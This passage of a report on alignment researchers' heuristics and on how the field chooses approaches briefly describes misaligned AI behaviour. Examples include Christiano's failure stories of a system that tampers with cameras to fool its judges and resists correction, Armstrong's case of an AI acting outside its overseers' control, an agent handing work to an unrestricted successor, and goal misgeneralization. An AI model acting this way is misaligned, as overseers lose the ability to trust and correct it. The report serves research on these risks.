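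Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, draw a stronger conclusion. They treat human evolution as evidence that training a system on an objective does not reliably make it care about that objective. Soares also argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not, as happened with humans.

Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution influenced people's values only indirectly, by selecting genes that shape the brain's rewards and learning rules. Each brain then learned its values during life. AI training adjusts the network itself, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime a closer comparison. He also argues that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let people pass on knowledge that had previously died with them. In his view,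 AI training has no similar bottleneck, so the human case is no reason to expect a similar jump.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that animal breeding is a better source for the analogy than natural selection because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient, at least in familiar conditions. Other critics point out that there are now eight billion people, so humans have done well by evolution's standard. Soares responds to this kind of argument that people who valued reproductive success for itself would compete to become sperm and egg donors.

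Comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime, rather than to evolution, still leaves the worry that a learned goal can differ from the signal that produced it. People don't simply pursue the brain's reward signal, and many would refuse a drug that maximised it. The two analogies differ over how large and how predictable the difference will be. The evolution analogy can't settle this because it is a single case, chosen for its outcome. It can show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

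The analogy has been more useful as a source of hypotheses. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested a similar failure directly. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The failure became less common when some training levels had the coin elsewhere. Developers can plan such a correction, which natural selection could not do. The result is evidence about trained networks whether or not evolution resembles training, though a small game-playing agent is far from an advanced AI system.

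### Incomplete contracts

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and someone who carries it out the agent. The principal can't foresee every situation or observe everything the agent does, so any contract between them is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI, with the designer as the principal, the AI system as the agent, and the reward function as the contract.

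"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though an employment contract doesn't mention vases either, because laws and social norms fill in the contract's missing terms. This suggests that designers should not rely on writing a complete reward, and should also build systems that can learn and apply such norms.

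The analogy led to a precise result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), where Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a principal who cares about several features of the world but rewards an agent for only some of them. They found conditions under which, when the features compete for limited resources, continuing to optimise the reward eventually makes the principal worse off without limit.

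In a simplified example, a designer values an answer by multiplying its politeness by its accuracy, and the two can add up to at most 9. The AI starts with a politeness of 1 and an accuracy of 4, for a value of 4. If the reward counts only politeness, training can first raise politeness to 5 without lowering accuracy, which increases the value to 20. After that, more politeness means less accuracy, and at 9 and 0 the answers are worth nothing. An early improvement therefore doesn't show that the reward is safe to keep optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting the principal update the reward over time can prevent the loss, much as people renegotiate a contract. Their proof holds whether or not AI systems resemble employees, but applying it to a real system requires checking that the proof's assumptions hold there.

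The principal-agent analogy is weaker as evidence about how dangerous advanced AI will be. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that research on principals and agents gives little reason to expect much worse problems when the agent is smarter than the principal. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that economists had rarely modelled agents more capable than their principals. If they are right, the absence of alarming results is not very reassuring.

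The mapping also fails for enforcement. Courts, reputation and the threat of dismissal make many human agents honor their contracts, but may have little effect on an AI system. A designer, however, can copy an AI system and test it in thousands of simulated situations, which no employer can do with a worker. The largest difference may be that contract theorists usually take the agent's preferences as given and look for payments that will make it behave well, whereas training shapes the preferences themselves. Theorems about how to pay a selfish agent may therefore be of little use for training an unselfish one.

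## Heuristics that alignment researchers use

Alignment researchers have described their heuristics in blog posts, meeting notes and training exercises. The evidence for them consists of researchers' statements that a heuristic helped and a few records that connect a heuristic to a particular idea. A comparison between the ideas of people who used a heuristic and those of similar people who didn't would be stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published one for any of the heuristics described here.

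### Asking how humans do it

In 2018, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, met to discuss the heuristics they used. One heuristic in the meeting notes is to ask how the human brain, nature or society solves a problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper comparing reward functions with employment contracts fits this heuristic, because it draws on how society solves a problem. The notes also list contract theory, but that doesn't establish that the question led to the paper.

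Asking how people handle a problem sometimes shows that it doesn't need to be solved. Some theorists have looked for ways an AI system could prove that its future self will act well. People make plans without being able to prove this about themselves, so perhaps an AI system could too.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes drew a specific proposal from the human case. If something made a person feel strongly that the moon was good, their plans would gradually shift towards the moon. By analogy, a developer might find the activity inside an AI system that represents human flourishing and attach a strong positive value to it. Byrnes sets out his reasoning from brain to proposal, so the origin of the idea can be traced, but it is not a tested method. He also sees a weakness in it. A person in an unforeseen situation can keep consulting their social instincts, whereas an AI system without such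 instincts might form a preference almost at random.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers had neglected evidence from humans, whom many had dismissed as too messy to learn from. But people do come to care about things in the world, so there must be an explanation of how this happens, whereas many questions about hypothetical AI systems may not have an answer.

The human answer may depend on conditions that AI systems don't share. The post *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* proposes copying the brain's social mechanisms. One reader replied that power tends to corrupt people, so their good behaviour may not survive a large increase in ability. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also point out that the norms and institutions that constrain people don't yet constrain AI systems.

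The opposite mistake is to assume that only a human-like solution can work. Image classifiers are useful even though they recognise objects in somewhat inhuman ways, and small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, suggests that the same could be true of motives. If alien drives are behind the good behaviour of current AI systems, similar drives might also produce good behaviour in more powerful ones.

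### Imagining a well-intentioned but ignorant AI

In the four posts of *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) took the viewpoint of an AI system that wants to do what humans want but doesn't know what that is, and worked out how it would handle several standard alignment problems.

In one post, a well-intentioned AI has learned to walk through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. It is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training is equally consistent with a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things. An AI that settled on one interpretation might ignore the other object, but the well-intentioned AI visits both. It chooses which to visit first based on how likely each interpretation is and how the maze is laid out. It would also go to some trouble to ask its designers what they meant.

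Armstrong imagined a well-intentioned AI to study Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once someone optimises it. He concluded that the danger shrinks if the AI weighs several possible rewards instead of committing to the most likely one, and if the true reward is among them and has a fair probability. The AI must also put the rewards on a common scale and know whether they have diminishing returns. Armstrong writes that an earlier post with these conditions came from the same exercise, so the idea can be traced to the heuristic, though only through his own account.

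In the last post, Armstrong imagines running a division of a company where management cuts next year's budget if the division underspends. The division has made all the widgets it can and has 10% of its money left, but will need a full budget next year. A director who shares the company's goals, and understands the situation better than management does, may waste the remaining money to protect next year's production. To management, this looks the same as what a director with bad intentions would do. Armstrong concludes that an AI system can be aligned with its overseers without being under their control, and that such systems would make dangerous ones harder to detect.

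This heuristic suits problems caused by ignorance. It can't show researchers how to give an AI system good intentions, because using it means assuming the system already has them. It also makes the remaining problem look easier, because the person who is imagining brings human common sense. Armstrong saw at once that "door" and "red thing" were the likely interpretations, but a real system might not consider either.

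Armstrong later worked on concept extrapolation, which aims to make an AI system's goals change sensibly as its understanding of the world changes. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes training images in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have "sad". A system could learn to recognise either the faces or the words. The puzzle has the same form as the maze, but this similarity doesn't show that the earlier exercise led to the later research.

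### Proposing an algorithm and looking for a way it could fail

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm for training an aligned AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which the system deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds one such story, even if it is unlikely to come true. Thinking of a story is usually faster than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so he can go through many ideas.

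Christiano gives a sequence of three proposals, each a response to the failure of the one before:

- **Human feedback.** An AI system predicts what cameras would record if it carried out a plan, and people judge the predicted video. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the judges do. It finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks better than any real outcome could.
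- **AI assistants.** Other AI systems help the judges by pointing out consequences they would miss. This fails if the system's knowledge of events off camera comes from a learned model too complex to divide into pieces that the assistants can examine.
- **Imitative generalization.** Developers search for models of the world that people can understand and use to predict the video themselves. In the failure story, the best model simulates the world atom by atom. Explaining how atoms relate to people makes the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves the explanation out.

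Adding detail to the last story led Christiano from a bad objection to a better one. The story contained a contradiction, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a milder version of the problem remained, in which the system uses concepts that are unfamiliar to people but less detailed than atoms.

This is the best-documented case among the alignment heuristics, because Christiano published the proposals and most of the objections as he went. The unsolved problem of learning what an AI system knows about events off camera became the subject of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, but none solved the problem.

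ARC's theoretical work has since moved on. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan to monitor training for structure that appears inside a model, then use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would train the model to lower the estimate without waiting for a failure. So far, this is only a hope. Christiano's two steps have helped produce a research programme, but it has not yet produced an algorithm that survives them.

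The main danger of judging methods by imagined failures is rejecting one that would work well on real systems because it fails in a contrived story. Christiano concedes that real neural networks won't learn anything as simple as the models in his stories, but he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complex reasoning. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

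The two steps also require a lot of judgement. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows when a failure story is compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised a similar objection to the AI-assistant approach years before Christiano switched to a different one. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until shown otherwise. But Shah could object to every proposal on the general grounds that developers can't fully control what a network learns, whereas Christiano wanted a concrete account of how something bad happens. Shah concluded that the method would probably work better for Christiano, who had a clearer sense of what counts as a valid story.

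### Asking which threat a proposal addresses

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm. In an online discussion of alignment heuristics, one participant guessed that Shah evaluates a proposal by asking which part of a threat model it would change. This guess is weaker evidence than Shah's own account would be.

*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* gives an example of how the question can be used. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Suppose someone proposes building an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but takes no actions, on the grounds that it would have no reason to act against people. Even if that is true, another company might release a dangerous AI agent six months later, and the oracle would do nothing to stop it. The proposer could respond by training the oracle to predict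 whether a research project will have catastrophic consequences, and to suggest how to persuade the people running it to stop.

The question changed the proposal from a safe product to a tool for preventing someone else's disaster. But this is a teaching example with a deliberately obvious flaw rather than a record of a discovery.

Asking about threats can show that a method solves the wrong problem, but it favours threats that somebody has already described. A researcher studying how language models store information may not know which threat the work will help with, or may discover a new one. Asking about threats is therefore safer for choosing between finished proposals than for deciding which early ideas to pursue.

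### Exercises for new researchers

In summer 2022, John Wentworth taught research skills to participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They worked in teams of three, each made up of a theorist, an experimentalist and a person who helped the others explain their ideas.

In Wentworth's framing exercise, participants take a concept such as stable equilibrium and find three examples unlike any they have thought of before. They then ask what is interesting about each example when viewed through the concept. For example, a participant might see a research field as a stable equilibrium if reviewers favour familiar methods and researchers choose methods that reviewers favour. The participant could then ask how large a change it would take to move the field out of that equilibrium.

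Wentworth argues that this should help because people often know a useful mathematical concept but fail to notice where it applies, and because unusual examples show which parts of the concept are essential. The first reason fits the experiment with management consultants, although the researchers there supplied suitable cases, whereas Wentworth's participants have to find their own. The exercise can also mislead, because someone looking for equilibria will see them in situations that are actually changing.

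In another exercise, the "game tree of alignment", a group lists strategies for making AI safe, ways each could fail, ways to repair it, and ways the repairs could fail. When the tree gets too big to manage, the group looks for problems that recur in different branches.

The document *Alignment Game Tree* shows the kind of result this produces. One branch starts with an AI system that has only five minutes and limited resources for each task. The system might hand its work to a successor without those limits. Banning successors would require a precise definition of a successor. Another option could be to make finishing within five minutes one of the system's actual goals, but defining that goal might be as hard as the original alignment problem.

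Questions beginning "How do we know" appear five times in this short document, in branches about learning human values from data, building them into an AI system's habits, and using AI systems to supervise slightly smarter ones. This suggests that in all three it is hard to check whether a method has worked. Most of the strategies in the tree were already familiar to alignment researchers, so it seems to have helped its contributors understand the problem more than find new solutions.

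The evidence for these exercises is testimony. Wentworth says that participants reported getting a lot out of doing each exercise once, but that he doesn't know how often people should repeat them or whether the skills last. Several researchers, including Christiano and Abram Demski, have recommended versions of the game tree, which shows that experienced people find it natural to work this way. Looking for failures also resembles a pre-mortem, and the flu-plan experiment did not settle whether pre-mortems improve judgement.

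### Lists from philosophy and other fields

The philosopher Alan Hájek has collected heuristics for finding arguments and counterexamples. In *Creating heuristics for philosophical creativity*, Hájek (2018) responds to the view that creativity is innate by pointing out that people can learn and teach heuristics, often easily. Daily Nous' *A Taxonomy of “Philosophy Moves” (updated)* (2025) lists several of them, including checking extreme cases, applying a claim to itself, and moving an argument from one subject to another.

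Hájek, for example, tests the claim that every event has a cause by starting with the most extreme event, the first, which had nothing before it to cause it. He applies self-reference to the theory that a person's confidence in a statement is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. Someone can be confident that they won't bet on anything today, but a betting price can't express this.

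Alignment researchers use similar heuristics. Christiano's failure stories are extreme cases, and one heuristic in the CHAI notes is to ask how one would solve a problem with unlimited resources. The notes' example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In each field, an extreme case simplifies the search, but people still have to judge what that case implies.

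Williamson (2024) argues in *Heuristics in philosophy* that philosophers rely on quick, imperfect rules when they decide whether a counterexample succeeds. One such rule is "Small changes don't matter". Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps applying the rule will eventually call a single grain a heap. People may make similar mistakes when they judge failure stories about advanced AI, because nobody has observed the situations described.

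Hájek calls the heuristics a starter set and warns that "there are no shortcuts to profundity", according to WOSU (2017), a public broadcaster in Ohio. A graduate student commenting on the Daily Nous list found the heuristics very helpful for understanding other people's arguments, but less helpful for writing new ones. This is only one person's testimony, but it suggests that a heuristic can help with criticism without helping much with invention.

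The twenty research heuristics described at the start of this report come from *Heuristic-Based Ideation for Guiding LLMs Toward Structured Creativity* (Liu, Liu and Tan, 2026). The list covers more of the research process than Hájek's, including investigating anomalies, reconciling conflicting findings and looking for flaws in an idea. Its examples include the mould that led to penicillin and the studies of the visual system that inspired image-recognition networks. These discoveries are traceable, but nobody made them by following the list, which was written much later.

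The survey of working researchers gives the list some support. Eight postdocs and five professors rated each of the 20 heuristics as very, moderately or not useful in their field. Of the 260 ratings, 55% were "very useful" and 36% "moderately useful". Thirteen heuristics got a "very useful" rating from a majority, though a majority can be as few as seven people.

These ratings are opinions, and they don't show that the heuristics produce better ideas. The raters judged descriptions of the heuristics and didn't compare ideas produced with and without them. A researcher may call "investigate deviations from expectations" very useful because they already do it, in which case reading the advice wouldn't change what they do. The survey also had no other list of advice for comparison, so the raters might have been just as positive about any sensible research advice.

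People can also misjudge techniques they have just tried. In a 1993 study by Paul Paulus and colleagues, people who brainstormed in groups rated their own performance higher than people who worked alone did, although the groups produced fewer ideas.

### Why failed uses go missing

Researchers seldom write about heuristics that led nowhere, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose 200 researchers each spend a month on a problem, and half of them use a heuristic that has no effect. If 5% of each half have a good idea, five people can truthfully report that they used the heuristic before their success. If only those five write about it, readers will see five successes and none of the 95 failures.

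The same bias affects whose advice people notice. Readers pay more attention to the heuristics of successful researchers, but those researchers may owe their success to knowledge, funding or good colleagues instead. A less successful researcher may have used the same heuristic for years without anyone hearing about it.

Alignment researchers, like Dunbar's molecular biologists, may also sincerely misremember how an idea arose. Notes made at the time are better evidence, which is one reason Christiano's posts are valuable. The posts preserve rejected algorithms too, but they don't show how often someone spent weeks telling failure stories and learned nothing.

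### The case for knowledge, experiments and taste

Some researchers think good ideas come mostly from knowing a subject well and getting feedback from experiments. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *My research process* (2025), he describes research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose or which odd result to investigate. He thinks people learn most of this through experience, though talent also matters.

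Detailed knowledge can lead researchers to ideas that general instructions can't. For example, researchers have found that language models often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activity. Someone who knows this can ask whether flattery has such a direction and whether weakening it would make a model more honest. Without that knowledge, reversing an assumption or imagining another viewpoint is unlikely to lead to the same idea.

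Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs plenty of data. An experiment may give feedback within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. Nanda therefore considers a mentor perhaps the biggest help. He advises researchers to predict a mentor's answer before asking a question and, if the answers differ, to find out why. He also recommends writing down predictions about experiments and reviewing them afterwards.

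Some of the people who recommend heuristics partly agree. Wentworth argues that there are too many possible theories to search without experiments to rule most of them out, although theory is needed to decide what to measure. Choosing the right heuristic for a problem is a matter of taste, and Liu, Liu and Tan say that language models still need to learn when and how to use each one.

The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues also show that good feedback matters. In their work on flattery, demanding surprising methods didn't make up for a benchmark that missed part of the problem.

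Still, testimony about taste is no stronger a kind of evidence than the support for heuristics. Nanda draws on his own research and mentoring, and survivorship bias applies to experienced researchers' confidence too. He warns that people usually become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are reliable. Experience can also cause fixation, as it did for most of the chess players who knew the familiar checkmate. A student who learns to predict a mentor's taste will also learn any mistakes in it.

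Taste is also hardest to acquire for AI systems that don't exist yet, which may be where alignment researchers need it most. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* points out that scientists normally develop taste by testing their ideas against reality, which people can't fully do for these systems. It recommends alternating between proposals and objections instead. This is a reasonable use of the heuristic, but the objections come from other people's intuitions, so a group with shared blind spots could practise for months without discovering them. Experiments on current systems can correct some of these errors. If researchers also used the prediction logs that Nanda recommends to note which heuristic they had applied, they would have a record of the failures as well as the successes.

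## When a research field settles on too few approaches

A field can neglect a good approach even when all its members choose sensibly. Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study how this happens, and other researchers have looked for signs of it in publication records. Neither kind of evidence comes from alignment research, where people mostly argue about the question from experience.

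### Dividing researchers between methods

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival methods. If everyone has the same evidence and picks the method most likely to succeed, they will all pick the same one. But the tenth person to work on a method usually adds less than the first person to try another, so the community may do better if some people work on a less promising method.

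In this invented example, a field has ten researchers and two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of success if all ten work on it and a 59.5% chance if seven do. Method B has a 26% chance if the other three work on it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, moving three people from A to B raises the chance that at least one method works from 60% to 70%.

Kitcher argued that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves well between methods without anyone planning it. Suppose that when a method works, a randomly chosen member of its team gets the credit. While all ten researchers work on A, each has a 6% chance of credit, but the first to switch to B would have a 15% chance. Researchers keep switching until three work on B. A fourth would lower their own chance from 8.5% to 7% by switching, so the other seven stay with A.

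The pursuit of credit divides researchers well among methods only if they know roughly how promising each method is and if credit goes to those whose methods succeed. In alignment it can take years to learn whether a method succeeded, so credit probably depends more on papers and citations, which may not lead to the same division.

### One run of Zollman's model

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know each method's odds of success, which real researchers have to learn. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model from economics in which researchers choose between methods, see how well theirs works, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.

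In the version below, whose numbers are invented, an old method is known to work half the time. A new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and nobody knows which. The true rate is 60%. Four researchers, Ana, Ben, Cem and Dia, each start out 60% confident that the new method is better and use whichever method they currently favour. Under Bayes' rule, every success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5.

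In the first round, each researcher tries the new method ten times. Ana succeeds six times, Ben five, Cem three and Dia five. The total is 19 successes and 21 failures, slightly worse than the old method. If everyone hears every result, all four drop to 40% confidence and return to the old method. Nobody tests the new one again, so they never discover their mistake. A total this low or lower would occur in about 7% of first rounds.

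Now suppose the four sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours. Ana doesn't hear about Cem's bad luck, so she sees 16 successes in 30 trials, becomes more confident and carries on, while the other three give up. In the second round she has six successes in ten, and Ben and Dia return when they hear this. In the third round Ana, Ben and Dia each have six successes, and Cem, who hears from Ben and Dia, returns as well.

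| Confidence that the new method is better | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, if everyone hears everything | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Ana, in the ring | 60% | 77% | 88% | 99% |
| Ben and Dia, in the ring | 60% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Cem, in the ring | 60% | 23% | 23% | 60% |

Each person in the ring sees fewer results and so is easier to mislead, but bad luck is less likely to mislead everyone at once. In Zollman's simulations, a community could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but more reliable communities also took longer to settle on an answer.

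In a 2010 paper, Zollman used research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of settling on too few approaches. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found none in the stomach, and most of the field turned to other explanations. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea, and bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers.

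### When hearing less is an advantage

Later simulations showed that limiting communication helps mainly when there are few researchers, each runs few trials, and the methods are nearly equal. If each of the four researchers above ran 100 trials instead of ten, the chance of bad luck ending the testing in the first round would be less than one in 10,000. Sharing everything would then be almost as safe and much quicker. A real community seldom knows which of these situations it is in. Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex".

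A more robust result is that communities do better when they try several methods for a while before settling on one. Philosophers call this transient diversity, and there are other ways to get it. In a related model, groups whose members copied any colleague doing better than themselves eventually beat groups whose members all copied the best performer. Stubborn researchers can also keep a method in use. But stubbornness combined with poor communication does harm because people then keep using bad methods too. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) likewise warns that ways of creating diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works.

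Alignment researchers often have few results and noisy ones, and in those conditions hearing less about each other's results might help. But withholding results would also stop colleagues from finding errors in them. A deeper problem with applying the model to alignment is that its researchers always learn whether a trial succeeded. On the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people may instead count a trial as a success if it leads to a publishable paper. More trials would then make them more confident in a method that produces papers, regardless of how they share results.

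### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

The largest study of narrowing in science concerns AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model identified 310,957, less than 1% of the total, and agreed well with expert labels on a sample.

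Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. In each field, they randomly drew 1,000 papers that used AI and measured the distance from their average position to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the papers that used AI. A single odd paper can determine this distance, but the papers that used AI were also more concentrated by a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers spread over topics.

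Hao and colleagues suggest that the narrowing comes from the availability of data. AI use was more common on topics with plenty of data, whereas a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. The narrowing doesn't seem to come from AI papers inspiring less varied work. Papers that cited an AI paper were slightly more varied than papers that cited a non-AI paper, though they cited each other 22% less often.

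The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI, although the gap in output remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. The finding about breadth is also limited because it compares AI papers with other papers, rather than a field before and after AI arrived. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample. A field could even become broader overall if AI users added new topics while everyone else carried on as before.

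Most of the AI in these papers was also older machine learning, not chatbots or research agents, which have their own tendency to converge on the same ideas. The study left out computer science, where most technical alignment research is done. Its findings make it plausible that researchers gather where progress is easiest to demonstrate, but they can't show that alignment researchers do.

### The charge that alignment researchers choose easy problems

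In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight only because he can see there. He argues that most researchers work on problems where they can make progress and neglect those that may decide whether advanced AI is safe.

His main explanation doesn't assume that anyone acts foolishly. He imagines two newcomers with a few months of funding. Alice works on a problem ARC posed, how to learn what an AI system knows when its sensors can't be trusted. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. He produces some small results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. If this happens many times, most of the field ends up working on tractable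 problems, whether or not they are the important ones.

Wentworth adds that AI companies tend to adopt the views of safety researchers whose theories allow the companies to keep building. He also thinks that people who glimpse a hard problem and see no way to start on it turn back to an easier one, then find a justification. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

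Wentworth assumes in the post that the field has gone wrong and refers readers to earlier arguments for that claim. He also concedes that his account of Alice and Bob would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. So even if the account is correct, it explains why effort is concentrated but doesn't show that this is a mistake.

Many researchers replied. Leo Gao of OpenAI pointed out that critics once dismissed neural networks as only superficial progress on intelligence, and that few people noticed some of the most important early papers on making language models larger. Work that seems to avoid the central problem may be the first step towards solving it. Wentworth partly agreed. He thought research on the internal workings of models could plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

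One commenter objected that worst-case arguments against debate don't rule out a version that works well enough in practice. Wentworth had also blamed recruitment from university student clubs. Someone with figures from MATS, the training programme where Wentworth had taught, replied that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals.

Another reply to *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that persistence can also waste researchers' effort. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong about at least some. A researcher who refuses to be distracted may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this kind of persistence had historically set alignment researchers back as much as streetlighting. Zollman's work on stubbornness gives a related reason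 for caution about Wentworth's remedy. A separate community could protect an unpopular idea, but if its members are also very sure of themselves, it could protect a bad one just as well.

Wentworth's explanation could be tested, since it predicts that people who start on problems with few visible results will leave them more often than equally able people who start elsewhere. Funders could check this by recording what each grantee set out to do and what they were working on two years later. Commenters suggested that researchers publish failed attempts so that newcomers don't have to rediscover the same obstacles.

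### How many people work on each approach

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year's papers and posts by approach and, for many approaches, estimates how many people work on them. The table gives a selection.

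| Approach | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's behaviour through training | 18 | over 500 |
| Splitting a model's internal activity into understandable features | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse-engineering the computations inside models | 33 | 100–200 |
| Getting safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy | 22 | 5–50 |
| Learning from the brain circuits behind social instincts | 6 | 1–5 |
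| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 6 | 3 |

Whether the field looks concentrated depends on whether one counts people or papers. Training has far more people than any other approach, but several other approaches have more papers. Evaluation would also look large in a count of papers, since the review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 34 on testing models' capabilities. One reason the two counts differ may be that company teams who train models publish little of their work.

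The two sources must also define the field differently, because the approaches in the table add up to more than 600 people, so dividing 500 by 600 would give a meaningless share. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", which Wentworth says gets too much attention. The review would probably miss someone who spent the year thinking about an obscure problem and published nothing.

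Even a perfect count of the people working on each approach wouldn't show that the division is wrong. In the example based on Kitcher's argument, it was sensible for seven of ten people to work on one method. An approach with three people may be neglected, or three may be the right number.

### Productive mistakes and the Refine incubator

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, argues for a wider variety of approaches, though he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal. He thinks that science mostly advances through ideas that are wrong or incomplete but still capture part of the answer. Copernicus's sun-centred system, for example, did not at first predict observations as well as the older earth-centred system.

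Shimi adds that each way of looking at a problem reveals less new evidence as more people adopt it, so ten copies of the best researcher would be worth less than ten different researchers. This resembles the statistical case for varied ideas, applied to people. His historical examples may suffer from survivorship bias. He accepts that most strange ideas will be worthless, but he gives no way to recognise the useful ones early.

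Shimi tried to put the argument into practice with Refine, a three-month incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that other programmes usually paired newcomers with established researchers, who passed on their own way of seeing the problem. Refine's five participants had no such mentor. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how to think about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing their assumptions and flaws with him, and writing them up.

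Conjecture's Refine programme aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. By that standard, *What I Learned Running Refine* scores it zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a project to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all of them said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

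Shimi blames the recruitment more than the idea. He advertised mainly on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which many alignment researchers already come from, so he had little chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished the programme had included more structured exercises and an earlier search for holes in people's views of alignment. He didn't run a second cohort, partly because he had come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal.

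The result is weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. Even if each participant had a 45% chance of developing a radically different agenda, a group of five would have about a 5% chance of producing none. If only one in fifty similar people would do so unaided, a programme could raise that to one in ten and most cohorts of five would still produce none. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether Refine helped, did nothing or did harm.

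Shimi also made the assessment within weeks after Refine ended, which is early to judge a research agenda. Refine may also have had indirect effects. One participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped to organise ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth praises for bringing together people who work on the core problems. But he might well have done so without Refine.

### Prototyping neglected ideas

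AE Studio, a software company, looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked, works with theorists who lack engineers, and builds prototypes. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* says about 15 people work on this full-time and lists three papers. One is about training models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, to try to make the models less deceptive. Another studies what language models report about subjective experience when prompted to attend to their own processing.

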